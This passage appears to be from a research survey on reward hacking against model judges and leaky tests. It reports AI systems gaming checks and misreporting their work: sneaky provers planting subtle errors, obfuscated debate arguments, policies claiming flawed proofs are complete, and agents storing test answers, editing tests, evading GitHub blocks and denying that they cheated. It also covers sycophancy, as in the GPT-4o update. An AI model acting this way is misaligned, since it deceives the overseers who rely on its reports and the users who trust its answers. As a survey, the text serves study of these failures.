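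The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one question, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover miscalculated 9 × 5 as 36. By the third, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and concluded that the father was 75. Every multiplication in that solution is correct, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the solution with the question.

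By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the untrained model's. But the game improved the prover's own accuracy only half as much as training on correctness alone did. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

In a variant, the prover had no roles, and its reward was the verifier's score. This is ordinary training against a judge, except that the verifier got fresh labeled examples of the prover's errors between rounds. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people did not become measurably better at judging the solutions. The finding about people comes from a flawed pilot study, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired. If this finding holds up, training against a judge that is hard to fool is not enough to make outputs readable to people.

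Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by training one model, the solver, for correctness alone and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. On grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. Part of that difference may be because the prover in the original game could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily.

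A translator also has to avoid making the solver's wrong answers convincing. Kim and Lee's reward penalizes translations that do this, so it requires an answer key. The original game needs one too, so neither method applies directly to tasks where developers use a judge because they have no key.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

In the examples so far, a judge with enough time could find the error. Debate is a proposed method for cases where the judge could not do so alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and each points out the flaws in the other's case. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people played both the debaters and the judge, often on physics questions. In these trials, a dishonest debater could often construct an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can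 locate.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test proves that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any prime factors can pick some number X and claim that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. The physics arguments were much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

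They also describe how a debater can build an argument without knowing which of its claims are false. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must be strong enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After many steps, the argument either rests on something true or contains false claims strong enough to support almost anything.

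Checking individual steps helps little. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and would have to check 500 for an even chance. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who rejects every argument open to this objection will also reject many sound ones.

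Long arguments may also be unavoidable. The later discussion *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in a form an AI system can judge but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. Debates therefore explore only a few branches of the full argument and may miss errors in the rest.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument is trustworthy only if a random search could expose its flaws. The argument must therefore be either short enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong.

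People constructed these arguments deliberately, so the trials do not show that a policy would learn to write them in training. But a policy that writes long arguments and sometimes makes mistakes will produce a few by accident. In the example above, the judge would accept every sound argument and 98% of the flawed ones. Selection would then favor sound arguments only weakly, and if the flawed ones read slightly better, it could favor them instead.

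### Proofs written for model graders

A mathematical proof is also a long argument that a single false step can ruin. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that checking the final answer is not enough, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer to compare. The paper reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept invalid proofs as sound.

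DeepSeek trained a verifier to mark proofs as mathematical experts had: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while inventing errors to justify it. The developers added a second judge to check whether the reported errors existed. The quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by this same judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's marks remained as accurate as before.

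They then trained a policy to write proofs that the verifier marked highly. When the policy also had to assess its own proof, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues built honesty about errors into the reward:

reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × mark for the self-assessment

If the policy presents a hopeless proof as complete, it earns nothing, but if it correctly describes what is wrong, it earns up to 0.24. However, the verifier supplies both marks, so if it misses the error, the false claim of a complete proof earns the full reward of 1. The policy therefore has an incentive to admit an error only when the verifier can find it.

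DeepSeek retrained the verifier on new proofs that were difficult to check, so that it would keep up with the improving policy. An automated process generated many independent reports on each proof and used the second kind of check to test whether the errors they reported were real. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human marking, and quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The process labeled a proof correct if no report found a genuine error, so the next verifier would have been trained to accept any error that all the reports missed.

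The results are good evidence that a policy can train against a model judge without its approved answers becoming mostly convincing errors. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. However, the experts graded only the best proofs, so their grades don't measure the verifier's false-positive rate across everything the policy wrote.

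*QED-Nano* (2026) describes training a small model to write proofs, using a model judge with rubrics. The judge had to agree with people and be fast enough not to slow training, but the Qwen3 models that the developers tried could not reliably apply all the rubrics.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the grader to identify the earliest step with an error and to treat any instructions inside the proof as text to evaluate. If a step is plausible but lacks justification, the grader should note the gap and "judge conservatively". A vague step then loses marks even if it is true, so training should favor proofs that spell out their reasoning, but only if the grader detects the gaps.

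### How much of the loss comes from judges

Neglect of readability is enough to explain the results of Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only run. The reward depended only on correctness, so nothing kept the solutions readable. Wrong solutions earned no reward, so training did not favor convincing wrong solutions over other wrong ones. Such neglect should make both correct and wrong outputs harder to follow, so people should reject more correct outputs and accept more wrong ones.

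The increase in evaluators' errors was more one-sided in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Evaluators accepted many more incorrect programs but recognized correct ones about as well as before. Approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' errors by 14.4. If the programs' accuracy stayed exactly the same, wrongly accepted programs grew by about 14 points as a share of all programs, while wrongly rejected ones hardly changed. If accuracy rose by two points, wrong rejections still grew by only about one point.

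Neglect of readability could also explain this pattern, because evaluators who cannot read a program rely on running tests, which correct programs pass anyway. The control run is better evidence. Its reward for passing the full set of tests also ignored readability, yet the false-positive rate rose much less. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from rewarding wrong programs that passed a superficial check. The dense style itself may be due more to neglect and the length limit.

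On this reading, neglecting clarity makes outputs in general harder to follow, while training against a fallible judge also favors the errors that the judge cannot find. A translator like Kim and Lee's might make the outputs easier to follow. But if it were rewarded only for a judge's approval, it would be under the same pressure to make wrong answers convincing as the policy whose work it rewrites.

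## Length, formatting, confidence and agreement

Judges can approve a wrong answer even when it is easy to check. They often score an answer differently if it is longer, neatly formatted, confidently worded or in agreement with the user. These are surface features, meaning they affect the judge's score but not whether the answer is correct.

Some surface features are harmless. If a judge prefers bullet points and the policy learns to use them, the policy's answers look different but are correct as often as before.

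Other features indicate quality only at first. Suppose half of a policy's answers are long, and 60% of the long answers are correct compared with 40% of the short ones. A judge that favors length will then tend to pick better answers. But if the policy learns to pad its short answers, all its answers become long, accuracy stays at 50%, and length no longer helps the judge identify correct answers.

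A feature can also displace correctness. An assistant that knows the right answer but repeats the user's mistake has given up accuracy for agreement.

### How a reward model picks up a surface feature

When developers fit a reward model to human comparisons, the standard formula turns the rewards of the two responses into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices. The data don't include the reason for each choice, so if the winner was both more accurate and longer, the reward model can fit the choice by rewarding either feature.

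*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward model learned to favor length more easily than it learned most real differences in quality. In preference data from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. Yet the trained reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. During training, the model's confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so it had learned little about which answer was better. Where it was confident, it mostly favored the longer answer, even when people had chosen the shorter one.

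Balancing the data did not reliably remove length bias. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the WebGPT reward model no longer favored longer answers, but its accuracy at predicting choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On a set of synthetic conversations, the correlation between reward and length stayed at 0.62 after balancing.

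### Length

Training against the WebGPT reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, the reward barely rose, and Singhal and colleagues attribute only 2% of the total gain to anything other than length. For technical questions from Stack Exchange, they attribute 53% of the gain to factors other than length.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost matching the 58% with the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favored length themselves, but that cannot fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text and won only 48% of the time, so training for length had apparently changed the content too.

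Newer reward models often have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, using a wrong solution, a correct one of about 170 words and a padded correct one of about 480 words. An older model did much better at picking the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer ones did worse, sometimes preferring a concise wrong solution. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. (The convincing errors in Zhou's arithmetic experiment also became shorter, not longer.)

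Penalizing length directly can raise a model's stated confidence while lowering its accuracy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the Llama model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

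Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected the optimization from length to confidence. Short answers have less room for hedging, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. The loss of accuracy seems large compared with the small rise in confidence, so shortening the answers may have caused some of the loss in other ways.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction has removed a bias, overcorrected it or shifted it to another feature. The same corrected reward model can produce any of these outcomes, depending on the policy trained against it. To find out which occurred, developers have to use the corrected reward to train a model or select outputs, then measure several features of the results. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift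 to another feature.

### Formatting

To measure the effect of one preference at a time, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge. One copy of a language model graded each response against a rubric, and another checked for a chosen feature:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

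The researchers could then track the rubric score and the bonus separately. When they rewarded a particular layout while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow instructions, the model began exploiting the bonus after about 300 steps. It ended with 27.3% on a separate instruction-following test, down from 31.7% before training. Training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3%.

Formatting was harder to exploit than the other planted features. Even when asked directly for the layout, the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time. In a second experiment, on medical questions, the model never learned to exploit the layout bonus.

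An optimizer can also adapt to a judge's wording preferences without changing a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrites another's instructions and a third judges each draft, approving or rejecting it. After a rejection, the rewriting model gets up to three more attempts, with the judge's earlier objections kept in its context. Wahi warns that such a loop can converge on instructions that satisfy the judge instead of ones that improve performance on the task. The paper is a field report and doesn't measure how often this happens. Wahi also found that model judges gave code too much credit for tidy structure, conventional names and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that would appear only when the code ran.

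### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding this hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. A policy trained against these models would therefore get more reward by leaving out the hedge, even when doubt was justified.

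This bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activity separately for hedged and direct answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing uncertainty. They then removed that direction from the model's activity before the model calculated a reward. All five models penalized hedging less, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same method reduced the length biases, but it didn't work for agreement with the user.

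### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is inappropriate agreement or flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 labeled each pair of responses for 23 features, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

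Sharma and colleagues then used Claude 2's reward model to score responses to 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a response that agreed with the misconception over a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing responses, because the corrections gave no explanation, while each agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related reward model. The agreeing responses usually lost to corrections that explained the mistake, but they still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

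Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users' tastes and repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, some forms of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can explain only part of the behavior.

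More recent reward models still have this weakness. Fein and colleagues took questions on which each reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activity could not fix this without making them less likely to agree when the user was right, or causing other problems. This is understandable, since a good answer agrees with the user when the user is right.

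In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in three sets of human preferences. They measured how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. Community Alignment, the third set, comes from annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
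|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, both responses were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user's claim was valid, although invalid moral claims were a large exception in Chatbot Arena.

This makes it less likely that people simply reward flattery. It also suggests how a reward model could learn to reward flattery from mostly sensible choices. If users in the data are usually right, rewarding agreement fits the data well, and the reward model may never learn that the reward for agreement should depend on whether the user's claim is correct. Training a policy against that model then favors agreement whether or not the user is right.

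A written rubric can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against judges whose rubrics emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that suppressed those values. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

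### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

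OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the weighted combination of signals OpenAI uses in training. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

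OpenAI did not publish the weights, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose a frank reply scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but two points lower on user ratings. If user ratings have a weight of 20%, the frank reply wins by 0.8 to 0.4, but if they have a weight of 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

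The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to collect approval would do well on both. OpenAI has since said it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measured results are good.

The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer about a real product. The evidence that user ratings *caused* the behavior is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal.

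### Rubrics and two ways they fail

Rubrics seem to protect against surface features because the judge marks specific criteria instead of giving an overall impression. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as satisfied. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the responses against the same rubrics, but their marks did not affect training.

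This training can fail when the judge misapplies a criterion. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's scores leveled off. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not increase over time.

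The judges made three main kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims the response implied but never stated, and accepted text on the right topic that lacked the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Training led to more mistakes of the same kinds.

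The other failure occurs when the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when using the rubrics. When the same panel judged without rubrics, it preferred the *untrained* model's response on 78.4%. The panel also rated specific qualities on a seven-point scale:

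| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Concision | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to verifying that claims were true or to penalizing unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be false, bloated or off topic. After training, responses satisfied 42.5% of the criteria that reward presence, up from 27.6%, while performance on the other criteria fell slightly. Responses also grew longer and contained more incorrect claims.

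Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and they did not retrain with better-balanced rubrics. They also trained each setup only once. The panel judging without rubrics may have penalized long answers too heavily, as some newer reward models do, which would exaggerate the decline in overall quality. That bias would not explain the additional incorrect claims, though.

The researchers also propose a way to tell, without consulting a panel, when training has stopped helping. The policy writes responses with access to the rubric, and they compare how likely it is to write those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. This measure closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But it can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it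 uses the same rubric.

### Which planted biases training exploits

Wang and colleagues' planted biases also help show when a policy will find a judge's weakness. The four biases rewarded layout, particular words, phrases of blessing, and self-praise, and each was tested on two sets of tasks. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

Exploitation began earlier when the feature tended to accompany good answers at the start of training. Wang and colleagues measured this by dividing the odds of the feature appearing in successful responses by the odds of it appearing in unsuccessful ones. In the instruction-following runs, this ratio was 1.09 for the chosen words, which the policy began exploiting at step 116, and 0.53 for self-praise, which it began exploiting at step 478. This is probably because rewarding good answers also makes any feature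 that accompanies them more common, so the policy has more chances to earn the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

A bias that takes longer to find can still do more damage. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1% on a medical benchmark, down from 42.8% before training. The model trained without any bonus scored 47.4%. Some models got worse at the task they were trained for but declined little or not at all on Arena-Hard, whose model judge may share some of the preferences the models had learned to satisfy.

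### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* offers a simple defense against a policy that learns to satisfy the same few criteria every time. Without it, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical rubrics reached a score of 72% from its training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Such a template can satisfy a criterion like "well-organized" on every question, regardless of content.

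Rubric dropout ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step. All responses to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Suppose one response earns four points more than average on a single criterion, while another earns one point more on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both have an average advantage of two points. But the first response's advantage is either four or zero, while the second's is usually close to two. Broadly better responses therefore give a steadier training signal. *Rubric Dropout* presents this argument as an intuition, not an established explanation.

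Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. Late in training, it raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 points on science questions. The benefit came mostly from a slower decline, since peak scores were similar with and without dropout. In the largest science run, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In the medical run, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none.

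Dropout is less effective when criteria repeat each other. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved the results further. But no form of dropout can add a penalty for false claims to a rubric that never had one, so the problem of omitted criteria remains largely unsolved.

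### Whether people want these features

People may simply like long, well-formatted, confident and agreeable answers. If so, a policy that produces them is working as intended, and researchers who call this reward hacking are imposing their own taste on users.

It is reasonable to prefer some of these features. A longer answer may contain more useful information, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data suggest that people often value agreement when it is appropriate. Fein and colleagues therefore allow a reward model to consider length, as long as length alone doesn't make it prefer a wrong answer to a correct one.

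The objection is much weaker when a feature wins approval by hiding an error. Someone who accepts a confident answer usually wants it to be true, and would stop approving of it if they learned it was false. Sharma and colleagues' human raters mostly preferred helpful corrections to persuasive agreement with a misconception, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so they probably made mistakes more because they had trouble spotting the error than because they wanted flattery.

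People's apparent preferences also depend on how researchers ask. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable response by a wide margin, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Unlike the voters, the annotators were taking part in a project on people's differing values. Neither result alone shows what people would want from an assistant they rely on for advice.

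Some people may want validation even when they know their claim is wrong. Their approval then accurately reflects what they want, so a judge that predicts it is not making a mistake. Making the judge more accurate would not settle whether an assistant should provide that validation, because that depends on what the assistant is for.

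## How a misled judge differs from a leaky test

Automatic tests also accept wrong outputs, and training rewards those outputs just as it rewards outputs that fool a judge. Both failures count as reward hacking. A developer who finds a fault in a test can usually fix it and train again, so it matters whether the same approach would work for a misled judge.

### One task, two failures

A leaky test is an automatic check with a defect that lets an output pass without meeting the condition the check's author wanted to enforce. This definition doesn't depend on the policy's motives. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, takes the same view of loopholes in evaluations, where a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent. A misled judge assesses the output against the intended condition directly but mistakenly concludes that a wrong output is correct,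 whereas a leaky test applies a rule that fails to capture that condition.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The test suite has three lists: [3, 1, 2], [10, 4, 7] and [9, 9, 4], with answers 2, 7 and 4. One program stores these lists with their answers and returns 0 for anything else. Another sorts the list and returns the next-to-last number. It comes with the explanation that sorting puts the largest number last, so the second-largest must come just before it. This is wrong when the largest number appears more than once, so the program returns 9 for [9, 9, 4].

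| Program | Test suite | Reviewer who reads the code and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the test answers | Passes | Rejects |
| Sorts and takes the next-to-last number | Fails | Accepts |

The lookup program exploits a leak, and the sorting program misleads the reviewer.

### The argument for a difference in kind

The argument that these are different kinds of failure has five steps:

1. Someone who inspects an output can see that it exploits a leak, but a convincing error defeats the inspection itself.
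2. Developers can patch a leak and confirm that the patch works, but they cannot list a judge's errors.
3. A trick that exploits a leak works only in one environment, meaning one task with its own tests and tools. A convincing error also fools other judges and users.
4. A sound exact check stays sound however capable the policy becomes, but a fixed judge becomes less reliable as the policy learns what it accepts.
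5. Patching therefore suits leaky tests and does not suit misled judges.

The argument fits the two programs well because anyone who opens the lookup program will see the stored answers, and adding a few more test lists will make it fail. The argument fits many real cases less well.

### Exploits that are hard to spot

Blatant exploits are easy to see. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by storing the test answers or editing the test files. A model judge was very good at detecting unambiguous cheating, and extra hidden tests did little to improve detection.

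Subtler exploits are harder to detect. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested detectors on 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, 268 of which contained exploits. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. (The score, macro F1, penalizes both missed exploits and false alarms.) Models identified the type of exploit fairly well when an agent had tampered with the tests, but poorly when recognizing it depended on context, as with leaked information. They also tended to clear a session if the user in it had accepted the work, so a user who missed an exploit could mislead the detector too.

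People did well on the same records. But the researchers had already dropped the records their human reviewers rejected, roughly one in five, and this probably removed some exploits that people find hard to recognize.

Real runs pose similar difficulties. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looked for exploits by OpenAI's o3. METR staff read every run in three families of tasks and found far more attempted exploits than a search for suspiciously high scores had, because many attempts had failed. That search produced many false alarms, as did a model used to flag suspicious runs on other tasks.

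A policy may also misdescribe what it did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 reported slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The model's account seemed honest, so peralice, who was testing the model, at first thought the graders had wrongly accused it of cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

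So exploits are not always visible, but a simple experiment can often expose them. A tester can catch the lookup program without understanding it, by trying almost any fourth list. The sorting program fails only on lists whose largest number repeats, so a tester has to think of that case or find it by luck. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes such experiments easier by planting known exploits in coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Efroni does this because human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable.

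### Patches and their limits

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a successful patch. Models read descriptions of several eastbound and westbound trains and had to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The original check only tested whether the rule labeled each listed train correctly, so a model could pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one.

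The patch renames every train and car, keeps their colors and other attributes, and tests the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model, changing only which check supplied the reward. Midway through training, the copy rewarded by the original check began to pass that check more often than the renamed one, and the gap kept widening. For the copy rewarded by the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

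This is strong evidence that developers can sometimes fix a leak and confirm the fix, although the experiment covers only one kind of puzzle. It also shows that they may need such a test because a hurried reader could mistake a list of cases for a genuine answer. GPT-5 sometimes presented its list as a rule, such as that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, or another.

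Patching works less well when nobody knows how many leaks there are. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes several cases of agents finding another route after developers closed the first. Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its agents tried other commands to get around the block. OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months before the company noticed and fixed the vulnerabilities. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. A developer can confirm that a known exploit no longer works, but that doesn't rule out others. In an environment as complicated as a computer network, the possible leaks may be as hard to list as a judge's possible errors.

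A small test suite has the same problem even without any tampering. If the suite for the second-largest number lacked the list 9, 9, 4, the sorting program would pass. The suite would then be leaky by definition, since it accepts a wrong program, yet the program would look like an honest attempt and would still convince the reviewer. (Wen and colleagues' reward for passing two simple tests had this weakness.) Putting the list back would catch this program, but another wrong one may pass the new suite. Passing the tests shows that a program is right only if they cover every case that matters.

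However, developers can sometimes list a judge's errors. For example, a model judge may give a passing grade to text that makes no attempt to answer the question. Any reader would notice this, and the trick may work on only one judge. Developers can filter out such text before it reaches the judge, then confirm that the filter works. A judge with this flaw is much more like a leaky test than like the reviewer who trusted the sorting program.

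### What carries over to new settings

The lookup program's stored answers are useless on any other task, but a policy rewarded for an exploit might learn something more general. The reward makes that particular sequence of actions more likely, and it might also make the model more likely to look for exploits elsewhere, even where they require different actions. The post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* distinguishes these two effects and reports that fine-tuning on fairly harmless examples produced the wider one.

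EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test that measures models' ability to find exploits separately from their inclination to use them. Two open models were fine-tuned on examples of exploits, then tested on 13 types that their training had not included. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%.

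Exploits can spread between models without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) tested 20,111 agents, based on six frontier models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents were then given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Detecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading, as 34% of agents cheated even when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected it.

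Convincing errors do not always carry over to other judges or questions. The errors in Zhou's experiment fooled judges from other companies, but Wang's often did not, and Yue and Vance's mostly worked only on particular questions. The contrast between a misled judge and a leaky test therefore depends on comparing the narrowest test exploits with the most widely convincing errors.

The lookup program gives a wrong answer to nearly every new list, so its user will soon discover the problem. The sorting program, however, usually works, and it comes with the explanation that persuaded the reviewer, so a user who reads it may trust the program for the same reason.

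### Sound checks and misstated conditions

A sound check accepts no wrong outputs, so its false-positive rate stays at zero whatever the policy writes, but a fallible judge's false-positive rate can rise during training, as it did in the worked example.

This comparison is unfair, however, because it pairs a sound check with a fallible judge. A judge that never made mistakes would stay reliable, just like a sound check. A leaky test accepts some wrong outputs and rejects others, so training can raise its false-positive rate just as it can raise a fallible judge's. Egashira and colleagues saw this with their check that accepted near misses.

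Extra computation can also make a leaky test easier to exploit. In Helff and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-5-mini never used the shortcut at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high. Together, all the models used the shortcut 40 times on the easier half of the puzzles and 458 times on the harder half.

One advantage of exact checks is that they can be made sound for some conditions. A proof checker, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. But this guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what anyone wanted to prove.

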